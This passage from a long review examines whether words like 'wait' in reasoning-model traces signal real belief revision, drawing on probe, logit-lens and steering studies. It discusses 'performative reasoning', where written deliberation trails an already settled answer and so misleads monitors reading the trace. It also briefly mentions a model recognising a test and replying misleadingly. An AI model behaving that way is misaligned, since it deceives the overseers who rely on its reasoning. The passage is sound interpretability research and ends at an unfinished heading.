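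The researchers looked for reasoning shifts, a narrower category than markers. A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o classified what followed as a real revision, such as a new method or a rejected candidate answer. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. People also read 100 responses that lacked any cue and found no shifts in them.

The judge's reliability is less clear. On a small sample of 20 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. But the average kappa between pairs of human annotators was only 0.42, so people often disagreed about whether a trace contained a change of thinking. Kou and colleagues later found that automated judges of revision can reverse the trends found with human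 labels.

Shifts turned up in 6.3 percent of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were correct 2.57 percent of the time and traces without one 16.44 percent. This comparison is nearly useless as it stands. About five in six of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, so the low figure mostly records that it failed at Rush Hour. The results by domain are more informative:

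| Model and domain | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Raw difference, in points | Difference within the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.3 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 (may be zero) |

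The last column comes from a regression that controls for temperature and gives each problem its own baseline, which serves the same purpose as subtracting that problem's average. The adjustment shrinks the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 38 points to about 8, so most of that gap came from differences between problems. The remaining gap is still negative in mathematics. In crosswords, shifts were associated with better answers before the adjustment but had no clear effect after it.

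Cue phrases alone were a weaker sign of a wrong answer than shifts confirmed by GPT-4o. In one check on the smallest model's mathematics, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro flagged every trace with a cue phrase, whether or not a revision followed. Those traces were correct 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for the rest. When GPT-4o had to confirm a revision, the flagged traces were correct 16.2 percent of the time.

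They conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". Their measurements of token entropy only partly support this. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy doubled the odds of a shift in crosswords and raised them by 19 percent in Rush Hour, but lowered them by 42 percent in mathematics. One reason may be that token entropy also rises when a model could phrase the same thing in several ways. Anyone who treats "Wait" as a sign of uncertainty has to specify the kind of uncertainty and the task.

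These results also may not apply to leading reasoning models. The smallest model gained only four points in mathematics from its training, ending at 35 percent. The mathematics prompt capped responses at 750 tokens, too few for the long deliberation in which markers usually accumulate. The crossword prompt included an instruction to begin any reconsideration with "Wait, we need to reconsider", so some of the markers there came from that instruction. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as a check and again found lower accuracy after shifts in mathematics. But R1 solved barely half of the MATH-500 problems, while the best models solve more than 95 percent, so R1 was not working normally. The paper also gives two incompatible rates for R1's shifts on that benchmark, at most 0.25 percent in the text and about 5 percent in the tables.

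### Telling a model to reconsider

An instruction to reconsider might help even if a model's own shifts rarely do. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model answer once, then queried it again with a cue appended: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose 8.41 points, from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Simply resampling the answers would have produced roughly equal numbers of each change, so the second pass was better on average.

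The effect did not carry over reliably. Scores rose by 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 6 points and Llama 3.1-8B lost about 4. The experiment also compares the second pass with the first, not with a second pass that lacks the cue, so it can't separate the effect of the words from that of another attempt.

The paper presents the 8.41 points as a gain from triggering reconsideration under high entropy, but the figure covers all the paired answers, both confident and uncertain. The evidence conflicts on whether reconsideration is more valuable when the model is uncertain. With three differently worded cues and 500 pairs of answers for each, a one-standard-deviation increase in first-pass entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. In a much larger set of mathematics traces, the factor was 1.02, indistinguishable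 from no effect.

Even if a "Wait" that someone else put into the prompt reliably improved accuracy, that would show that such words can lead to useful work, but it would not explain why a model writes them on its own.

### Before and after the jump in probability

Accuracy at the end of a trace gives no information about timing. To get at that, Hwang and colleagues forced answers at successive points in each trace and computed the probability of the correct one. For an answer with several digits they multiplied the probabilities of the digits, each conditional on the ones before it. When a model got a question right, this probability usually leapt up at some point instead of climbing steadily. They located the leap by comparing the average over the four measurements before each point with the average over the four after it:

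$$t^*=\arg\max_t\left[\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}P_{t+k}-\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}P_{t-k}\right]$$

They then sorted every "wait" by its position relative to $t^*$. Those before it are "rethink" waits, as in "Wait, but actually ...", and those after it are "recall" waits, as in "Wait, but let me double-check ...". Many waits of both kinds occurred close to the jump.

How well a rethink wait signals revision can depend on which model wrote it. s1.1-32B, the model with little training, wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink waits as R1-32B. But a rethink wait in R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer within the next 384 tokens. Apparently s1.1-32B learned to use the word from its 1,000 examples more thoroughly than it learned whatever makes the word productive.

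None of this shows that the waits caused the jump. The two labels record only whether a wait comes before or after the highest jump in a trace, and any other word in the trace could be labelled the same way. A rethink wait may have led to the discovery that raised the probability, or it may simply have come before it. A window of 384 tokens can also contain a good deal of ordinary algebra. The informative comparison would be with windows of the same length that don't begin with "wait", but the reported comparison is between two models. Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational and say that testing the function of individual waits would take targeted interventions.

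One coarse intervention stopped the models from writing whole groups of words. Blocking the words associated with errors, including "Wait", "But" and "If", lowered R1-32B's average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.3 percent. The same kind of block raised s1.1-32B's accuracy slightly, from 70.2 to 71.2 percent. Words associated with wrong answers can evidently still help a model that has made a mistake.

The method can also miss belief revisions. It tracks the probability of the correct answer, which may not jump when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

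### What happens after the first answer

Many markers appear after the model has already written down an answer. *First Try Matters* examines this part of the trace in eight reasoning models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each model and used a language model to identify each line that proposed an answer. Human checkers accepted 94 percent of the identified lines. The researchers call the text between consecutive proposed answers a reflection, and they recorded whether the answer changed.

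More than 90 percent of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, whether it was right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Most reflections confirm the first answer because that answer is usually correct. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, its average accuracy was 80.9 percent, compared with 84.7 percent when it ran to the end, so the extra text removed about a fifth of its errors. The model may still have checked its answer when it found nothing wrong. But an overseer who sees a proposed answer followed by "Wait" should expect the answer to stay the same.

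The models also reflected more on easier benchmarks than on harder ones. On hard problems they took longer to reach a first answer and proposed fewer answers in total. This complicates the usual account, in which harder questions lead to more markers. That pattern may hold for doubts in the middle of a solution but not for checks after it, so a simple count of "wait" could combine two behaviors that change with difficulty in opposite directions.

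In other studies, too, these checks added little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes the verification that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ carry out after a first answer as mostly repetition of earlier reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find the sentence at which a model settles on its final answer. They found that later sentences still often open with hedging words. Outside mathematics, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write trick questions, explain why the failed ones broke the rules, and try again. About 85 percent of the failed second attempts broke the rules in the same way as the first attempts.

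Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to distinguish these confirmations from other reflections. They call a reflection self-affirming when it revisits earlier content and merely endorses it. They had a language model label the reflections in 500 solutions by a small version of R1, and its labels matched their own 80.6 percent of the time. They then examined the probability that the R1 model had assigned to the first word of each reflection.

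Self-affirming reflections began with less probable words than other reflections did. When the researchers had the model continue several times from the start of a self-affirming reflection, it sometimes wrote "Wait" and sometimes stated the next step. From the start of other reflections, it nearly always wrote a check. The same "Wait" can therefore be more probable in one place than in another, which a reader cannot see in the finished text. The two groups overlap, so probability separates them only roughly. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4 to 18.7 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the low-probability waits were unnecessary.

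### How training data shapes the habit

The words associated with errors hardly changed with model size. Hwang and colleagues compared smaller R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained in the same way, and found "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" on all three lists. Models of the same size with different training had different lists. Hwang and colleagues infer that training determines how a model uses these words and that size matters little, although all the models they tested come from one family.

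Kou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection. Base models already write reflective phrases, as critics of the "aha moment" pointed out in early 2025, and fine-tuning can add them where they are missing. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from a base that didn't use "wait", and 13 of them began using it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opened sentences with "but" 98 times and with "perhaps" 28 times. A researcher who counted only "wait" would have concluded that this model rarely expressed hesitation.

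How often a model writes "wait" also does not follow its ability. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 91.4 percent of MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The newer Qwen3.8-27B solved 96.4 percent and wrote it 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's R1-32B solved 89.5 percent and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000. A difference in marker counts between two models is therefore no evidence that one doubts or revises more than the other.

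Reinforcement learning can then amplify the habit. In one OLMo-3 run, the frequency of "wait" rose from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, and from 4.6 to 17.1 on GSM8K, a set of much easier school word problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same trained model wrote the word only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens when the prompt included worked examples in the benchmark's official format. Kou and colleagues describe "wait" after this training as a more sensitive but also more liberal alarm. The model wrote it more often after an inserted error, but also after correct steps.

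## Correction words compared with probe readings

To test whether a correction marker coincides with a belief shift, a researcher needs a reading of the model's belief at every step of the trace. Boppana and colleagues took such readings from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the readings with the points where correction markers appeared in the text. The same traces can therefore be used to test both the uncertainty claim and the timing claim.

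### How the probe reads a trace

The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept 5,280 questions in 57 subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and added the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. MMLU questions mainly require recall, while GPQA questions usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers saved the activations at every layer and token, and trained probes to predict the model's final answer letter, whether or not it was correct.

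Linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. A forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, describes a similar result with Google's Gemma-3 27B on 500 two-option questions. In traces averaging 260 tokens, linear probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model uses its reasoning as a scratchpad and works out the answer very late.

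There is another explanation, which the post also raises: the answer may be spread over many tokens. Someone who has written a conclusion at the top of a page doesn't rewrite it on every line. An attention probe can look back over the page. In its simplest form, it computes

$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad \hat p_t=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{i\le t}a_i h_i+b\Big)$$

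Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ in one layer, and $q$ is a learned vector used to score how useful each token is. The weights $a_i$ sum to one, so the probe takes a weighted average of all the activations up to the current token $t$ and classifies that average. If the model settled on B at token 40 and is checking arithmetic at token 400, the probe can still give most of the weight to token 40. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on traces cut at random points so that it would work on traces of any length.

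Their best attention probe for R1 identified the final answer 87.98 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in MMLU traces not used to train it. So at least for R1, the failure of linear probes doesn't mean the answer comes late. The forum post's result may have the same cause, or its probes may have had too little data, since they were trained on only 500 questions and each activation had about 5,000 numbers.

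Boppana and colleagues applied the MMLU probes to GPQA without retraining. The probes were 67.8 percent accurate for R1 and 50.7 percent accurate for GPT-OSS, so their readings are much less reliable on GPQA than on MMLU.

### Deliberation after the answer is settled

The researchers also gave each unfinished trace to another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked which answer the text was heading towards. This monitor could name a letter or decline to answer. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering identified the final choice long before the monitor did. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, especially for R1.

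Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation even though the model has already settled on an answer internally. They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace. The average difference in slope for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions, because the monitor was told that declining to answer was better than guessing too early.

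In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B more than 90 percent from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. If models write so much after settling on an answer, their correction markers might not reflect any change in belief.

### Confident and less confident traces

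To find out, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the traces again with a different prompt and flag three kinds of "inflection point":

- **Backtracks** correct earlier reasoning, with words such as "Wait", "Actually" or "No, that's wrong".
- **Realizations** bring a new insight that changes direction, as in "Oh" or "I see now".
- **Reconsiderations** question earlier reasoning, as in "Hmm", "But wait" or "Let me reconsider".

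The prompt asked Gemini to label only genuine changes of course, so if it followed its instructions, it should not have labelled a "Wait" that opens a routine check. The study is about announced changes of course, which are rarer than correction markers, though the labels rely heavily on the same words.

The researchers called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90 percent probability from start to finish. This was true of 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces.

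| Inflection points per step, MMLU | R1, confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 wrote an inflection, or stated change of course, about once every 50 steps in the confident traces and once every 22 steps in the others. The ratio between the two rates is nearly the same for GPT-OSS. This supports the uncertainty claim well, because the measure of confidence concerns the answer itself and doesn't rely on accuracy. But GPT-OSS wrote more inflections per step in its confident traces than R1 did in its less confident ones, so the same rate can indicate different levels of confidence in different models.

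The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflections per step. If that figure pools all the steps, about 85 percent of inflections were outside the confident traces, but so were roughly 72 percent of the steps.

The other traces don't necessarily contain belief shifts either, because the group includes any trace in which the probe ever reads below 90 percent. A trace in which the probe gave option B 70 percent throughout would belong there, although the model never revised anything. The group would also include a trace in which the reading for B climbed slowly from 60 to 99 percent. The table therefore compares traces in which the reading stayed at or above 90 percent with traces in which it didn't, rather than stable beliefs with changing ones.

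Two further problems make the twofold difference hard to interpret. First, the confident traces probably answer easier questions, and the comparison lacks the control for difficulty that Feng and colleagues used for accuracy. Second, the researchers sorted traces by readings from the whole trace, including those taken after an inflection. If writing "Wait, that's wrong" itself pushes the reading below 90 percent, the trace ends up in the less confident group because of the marker. Sorting by the reading just before each inflection would avoid this.

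### Timing within a trace

To test the timing claim, Boppana and colleagues found every probe shift of at least 20 points between consecutive steps, where a step is a paragraph. They then checked whether an inflection was more likely in the ten steps after a shift than in windows without one. They also ran the reverse test, looking for shifts after inflections.

For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a probe shift as in windows without one. This is consistent with the belief changing before the change appears in the text. The pattern disappeared on GPQA. Inflections barely predicted later shifts on either benchmark.

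The results for GPT-OSS are contradictory. The main text reports the reverse order, with inflections before shifts on both benchmarks, and suggests that writing the words may drive the change. But in the appendix, reconsiderations also follow shifts on MMLU. They appeared in 59 percent of the windows after a shift and 35 percent of the others. On GPQA, inflections were less likely after a shift. Changing the threshold or the window length substantially changed the results. The researchers conclude that their windows don't consistently capture the relationship between announced changes and probe shifts.

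In some individual traces, a correction in the text does coincide with a shift in the probe. One MMLU question asks what a `print` statement without parentheses outputs in Python 3. R1's text first favoured option B, which would be correct in Python 2, and the probe reached 90 percent for B. At step 38, R1 generated text about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to option C. This is a revision signal, but the statistics show that such cases are not typical enough to produce a stable pattern.

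The test could easily miss a real connection, so the results don't show that such cases are rare. The appendix defines a shift as a change in the probe's top probability. If this measure ignores which option is leading, it would miss a reversal from 70 percent on A to 65 percent on B but count a rise from 70 to 95 percent on the same answer. A reversal spread over several steps could also stay below the threshold.

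Ten steps is also a wide window for a model that reconsiders often. GPT-OSS averaged 0.064 reconsiderations per step, so if they fell at random, about 48 percent of ten-step windows would contain at least one. The probe was least accurate on GPQA, where the pattern disappears or reverses, so many of the apparent shifts it detected there may be noise.

The positive result is also open to doubt, because windows with a shift and windows without one can come from different traces. If some traces contain more shifts and more reconsiderations throughout, the two will tend to occur in the same windows even if they are otherwise unrelated. Comparing windows within the same trace would show whether reconsiderations are more common in windows with a shift, or only in traces with more shifts.

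### Flat readings in nine smaller models

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between settled answers and continuing text more widely, using nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. Only some of the models had reasoning training.

Instead of training a probe, they used the logit lens, which takes the model's own final calculation, from activations to token probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers as well. At the end of each step $t$, the researchers read the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer's token and treated the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text, writing $r_t=1$ if it had and $r_t=0$ if not. For a trace of $T$ steps, their measure of agreement is

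$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[\,\mathbf 1[p_t>0.3]=r_t\,\big]$$

If a model passes the threshold at step 3 of a ten-step trace but doesn't write the answer until step 8, the two measures agree at steps 1 and 2 and from step 8 onwards, so the score is 50 percent. The average over all models and benchmarks was 61.9 percent. Scores varied widely by task, from 4.4 percent for one model on ProsQA, a set of path-finding puzzles, to 91.6 percent for another on MMLU-Pro.

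The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0 percent were what they call confabulated steps, which they describe as text written after the answer has stabilized. The criterion is looser than that description, so it gives weaker evidence of performative reasoning. It requires only a mismatch at a step where the probability of the correct answer changed by less than two points. A reading that stays at 1 percent after the correct answer has appeared in the text also qualifies, for example when the trace lists the options before discussing them. About 85 percent of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the model did not settle two or more steps before writing the answer. The 58.0 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of mismatches where the reading barely changed.

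Like those of Hwang and colleagues, the readings track the correct answer, so they can miss a switch between two wrong answers. A model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted.

Li and colleagues checked whether the flat steps contributed anything. In 314 traces with 1,704 such steps, the committed answer never changed during a flat step, and the average probability was 0.851. The models did seem to have settled. But the researchers had selected these steps for their stable readings, so a change in the answer would have been surprising. A real check that confirms the answer also leaves its probability unchanged.

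Replacing the text is a better test. When the researchers replaced a flat step with text from another trace, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. The same swap at a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about two points. Flat steps apparently contributed less than other steps, though those didn't contribute much either. In a further test, cutting the trace at a flat step gave a correct answer 7.8 points more often than cutting at random. That comparison favours the flat step, because the researchers chose the flat step where the correct answer was most probable. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and there was none on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

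Li and colleagues didn't test correction markers, but their examples show that a model can write about checking its work while the probe reading stays flat. On one ProsQA puzzle, the reading for DeepSeek's R1-32B passed 80 percent at the first step, yet the model wrote more than 30 further steps, including an offer to verify the path. In a physics problem, the reading for Llama 3.1 8B kept the correct option at 89 percent or higher throughout, while the model's written calculation produced a different speed. The model then wrote that it had noticed a problem, since its result matched none of the options. If the reading is right, the model had found a fault in its derivation without revising its answer.

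### Readings at the marker itself

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the activation that produced each token was related to the correct answer. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to calculate for long vectors, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which roughly measures whether items that are similar in one set of vectors tend to be similar in the other.

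Most tokens had low, steady scores, with a few sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues counted a score $m_t$ as a peak if it satisfied

$$m_t>Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the scores in the trace. In six reasoning models, between 0.5 and 4.8 percent of tokens were peaks. When the researchers decoded the activations at the peaks into words, common results included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". The model computes these activations before it writes the word, so the peaks can't be a consequence of having written it.

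This is evidence that "Wait" often appears at an informative point in the computation, but not that the model is revising a belief there. "So" and "Therefore" also appear at peaks, and they usually carry an argument forward. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, "Therefore" went with correct answers and "Wait" with incorrect ones, yet both appear at peaks here. The peaks may mark places where the model selects its next step. A list of words common at peaks also doesn't show what fraction of all "Wait"s occur at peaks.

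The measure compares activations with the correct answer, so it also can't show that a model has moved from one answer to another. The traces averaged 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests that the researchers cut them off at 512. Reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, so the analysis probably leaves out most of the checks that follow a first answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) argues that the same words can lead a model into repeated, unnecessary verification in mathematics.

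*Understanding Aha Moments* averages the token probabilities in each sentence and interprets low values for sentences such as "Wait" and "Is that possible?" as uncertainty. But the paper's full lists of low-probability sentences also include remarks of satisfaction. In logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the least probable sentences from a small R1 model included "Good" at 0.03, "That fits" at 0.15 and "That's settled" at 0.25, as well as "Hmm" at 0.05. Low probability here seems to reflect the many ways of starting a short aside, and is a poor measure of confidence in the answer.

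The same paper argues that deeper layers of R1-style models increasingly blur the difference between easy and hard problems. Its evidence is a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. The reported scores for these models range from −0.045 to 0.007, so the activations hardly separated the difficulty levels in any layer.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer partway through a trace is correct. They split the traces at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", and used a language model to find and grade the answer in each piece. The probes were given the reasoning model's activation at the end of the piece, so most of the readings come from just before the model begins to reconsider.

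For a small R1 model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the probe ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 84 percent of the time. The model produced about seven answers per problem, and roughly 77 percent of them were already correct. Stopping at the first answer the probe rated above 0.9 used 19 percent fewer tokens than letting the model finish, with the same accuracy of 88.6 percent. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24 percent of tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

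So the model often wrote a marker and carried on when its activations already indicated that the answer was right. "Wait" can't have been a reliable report of doubt in those cases. But the experiment doesn't show whether low confidence makes a marker more likely. Because the researchers divided the text at the markers, a marker follows nearly every reading. Testing this would require readings from answers after which the model stopped or continued without a marker.

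### What a probe can show

All these comparisons assume that a probe reading reflects the model's belief. The standard objection is that a probe shows what a researcher can decode from the activations, and the model may not use that information. This is a serious problem for attention probes, which combine information from many tokens. A probe might combine facts that the model has so far represented only separately. The reading would then reach 90 percent before the model had settled on anything, and calling the rest of the trace performative would be a mistake.

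As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It identified the final answer 28.24 percent of the time, about as often as chance, and they conclude that the real probe isn't learning the task by itself. The control is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would fail after training on them. It is also hard to tell on MMLU whether a probe detects the answer the model will give or the correct answer, because the two differ only on questions the model gets wrong, and a strong model is usually right.

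Calibration is a better argument for the probe. When a calibrated probe assigns an answer 90 percent probability, that answer is right about 90 percent of the time. R1's probe was close to calibrated on both benchmarks, including GPQA, which it wasn't trained on. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 at 95 percent confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA they saved 33 percent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. So the information needed to answer is often present early.

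Good calibration still doesn't show that the model uses this information. A blood test can accurately predict an illness by measuring a substance that doesn't cause it. Calibration may also fail on new material. GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA. When Zhang and colleagues applied a probe trained on school-level problems to the harder AIME competition, its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 25 percentage points. When calibration fails, a fixed threshold such as 90 percent can put traces in the wrong group.

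Forced answering deals with the objection more directly, because the model itself gives the answer and no trained probe could have computed it instead. On MMLU, R1's forced answers were also accurate early in the trace. When the two methods disagreed near the start, the forced answer was right more often than the probe, so the probe was not finding answers that R1 was still unable to give.

But a forced answer shows what the model can produce on request, and the request may trigger the computation. A person can immediately answer that seven times eight is 56 without having had 56 in mind before the question. The forum post raises a different concern, that a model might recognize such a question as a test and give a misleading reply. A probe on an uninterrupted trace avoids both problems, so there is good reason to use the two methods together. Their results largely agree for R1 on MMLU, but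 agree less for smaller R1 models late in the trace.

The logit lens can also be misleading, because a sudden jump in its reading can come well after the reasoning that settled the question. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the minimum of an expression. When it wrote an inequality showing that the value must be at least 16, the reading for the answer was 0.00. One step later, when it wrote that the minimum was 16, the reading was 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have detected the model's readiness to write "16" rather than its knowledge of the solution. At about a quarter of all the steps they compared, another decoding method found the answer and the logit lens did not.

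To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer's token from the activations. In R1-32B on ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was correct in 55 percent of 20 cases. On GPQA-Diamond, it did so in no more than 10 percent of cases for any model. These figures come from whichever of four strengths had the largest effect on the answer's probability, and some of the altered outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but partly because spelling the answer requires it. The experiment does not show whether an internal belief influences the word "Wait", because the researchers recorded the effect on answers and did not count correction markers.

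## What inside the model triggers a correction word

Probes can show that correction markers are more common when a model is less confident, but they can't show that low confidence causes them. To test what causes them, researchers change the model's activations and count the markers it then writes.

### A direction the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a small R1 model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces. They collected traces for 300 prompts and had GPT-4o label the sentences in which the model backtracked. To get a steering direction, they averaged the activations shortly before those sentences and subtracted the overall average.

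The most effective directions came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They worked better than directions taken from the backtracking sentence. So the activations already contain something relevant to backtracking about ten tokens before the model writes "Wait".

The researchers also ran the base model on the same traces, which it had not written, and computed a direction from its activations. When they added this direction to the reasoning model at layer 10, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Adding either this direction or the one computed from the reasoning model to the base model had no such effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The base model therefore seems to represent something that tends to precede backtracking,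 but only the fine-tuned reasoning model uses it to backtrack.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It doesn't simply make "wait" more likely, because the logit lens doesn't decode it to "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers do decode to those words, but they steer the model less effectively. Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for evidence that the direction represents uncertainty, an obvious candidate, but they say in a summary of the work that the results were inconclusive.

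Adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, in text that still made sense, although the effect was much smaller. Perhaps the noise damages the computation and the model then detects that something is wrong. If so, part of any steering vector's effect could come from the disturbance rather than from the vector's meaning.

The direction is also a poor predictor of natural backtracking. Ward and colleagues found it active in much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and found backtracking where it was inactive. Steering with it at low strengths also had little effect. They suggest it is one of several internal cues that together lead to backtracking.

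Probes trained on a model's activations can predict backtracking, but not reliably. In *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, such probes predicted revisions better than features of the text did. Revisions made up 3 to 10 percent of the chunks in a trace and tended to cluster together. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary chunks, the best probe caught 47 percent of the revisions. If revisions make up 5 percent of chunks, only about a third of that probe's flags would be correct.

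### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined the same pair of models without choosing a direction in advance. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations as combinations of a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features, some of which correspond to something recognizable, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem.

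To find the features that influence "wait", they cut 620 traces just before the word first appeared. For each feature $j$, they wanted to know how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set the feature's activation $f_j$ to zero:

$$m_j=P(\text{wait}\mid x)-P(\text{wait}\mid x,\,f_j=0)$$

Here $x$ is the text up to the cut. A positive $m_j$ means that the feature promotes the word, and a negative one means that the feature suppresses it. Testing every feature separately would take more than 32,000 runs of the model for each trace, so they used a linear approximation:

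$$\hat m_j=f_j\,\big(v_j\cdot\nabla_h P(\text{wait}\mid x)\big)$$

The vector $v_j$ is the feature's direction in the activations $h$, and the gradient measures how quickly the probability of "wait" changes as the activations change. The study kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The promoting features were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But" in passages of backtracking. The suppressing features were more varied. Some were active where the model restarted its reasoning and others where it finished, including one that was active on the full stop at the end of a trace. More of the suppressing features were specific to the fine-tuned model, although the method for sorting features by model is imperfect. Fine-tuning apparently trained the model to omit "wait" in some contexts, in addition to writing it in others.

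The researchers then steered along each of the 100 features at ten strengths on a single problem, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Steering along many of the promoting features quickly reduced the output to "WaitWait...". Steering in the opposite direction made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features simply contribute to writing the word, and say it is unclear whether they can trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

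An intervention that makes a model write more correction words may therefore affect only the mechanism that outputs those words. This objection is weaker for the direction Ward and colleagues found, because it comes from an earlier layer and doesn't decode to "wait".

Conversely, steering along some features that suppress "wait" made the model return to its first approach or start over, which is effectively backtracking. A feature can evidently make "wait" less likely as the next token and still lead the model to backtrack.

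They also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, steering only the first 100 tokens because longer steering degraded the text. The model solved 81 problems without steering, 84, 81 and 79 with three suppressing features, and 61 with one promoting feature. The loss of 20 problems is unlikely to be chance, though the differences of two or three easily could be. All four features made the typical trace 21 to 45 percent longer, but the extra text didn't help accuracy. The loss with the promoting feature doesn't show that natural backtracking is harmful, because strong steering can damage reasoning in other ways.

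### A mistake as the trigger

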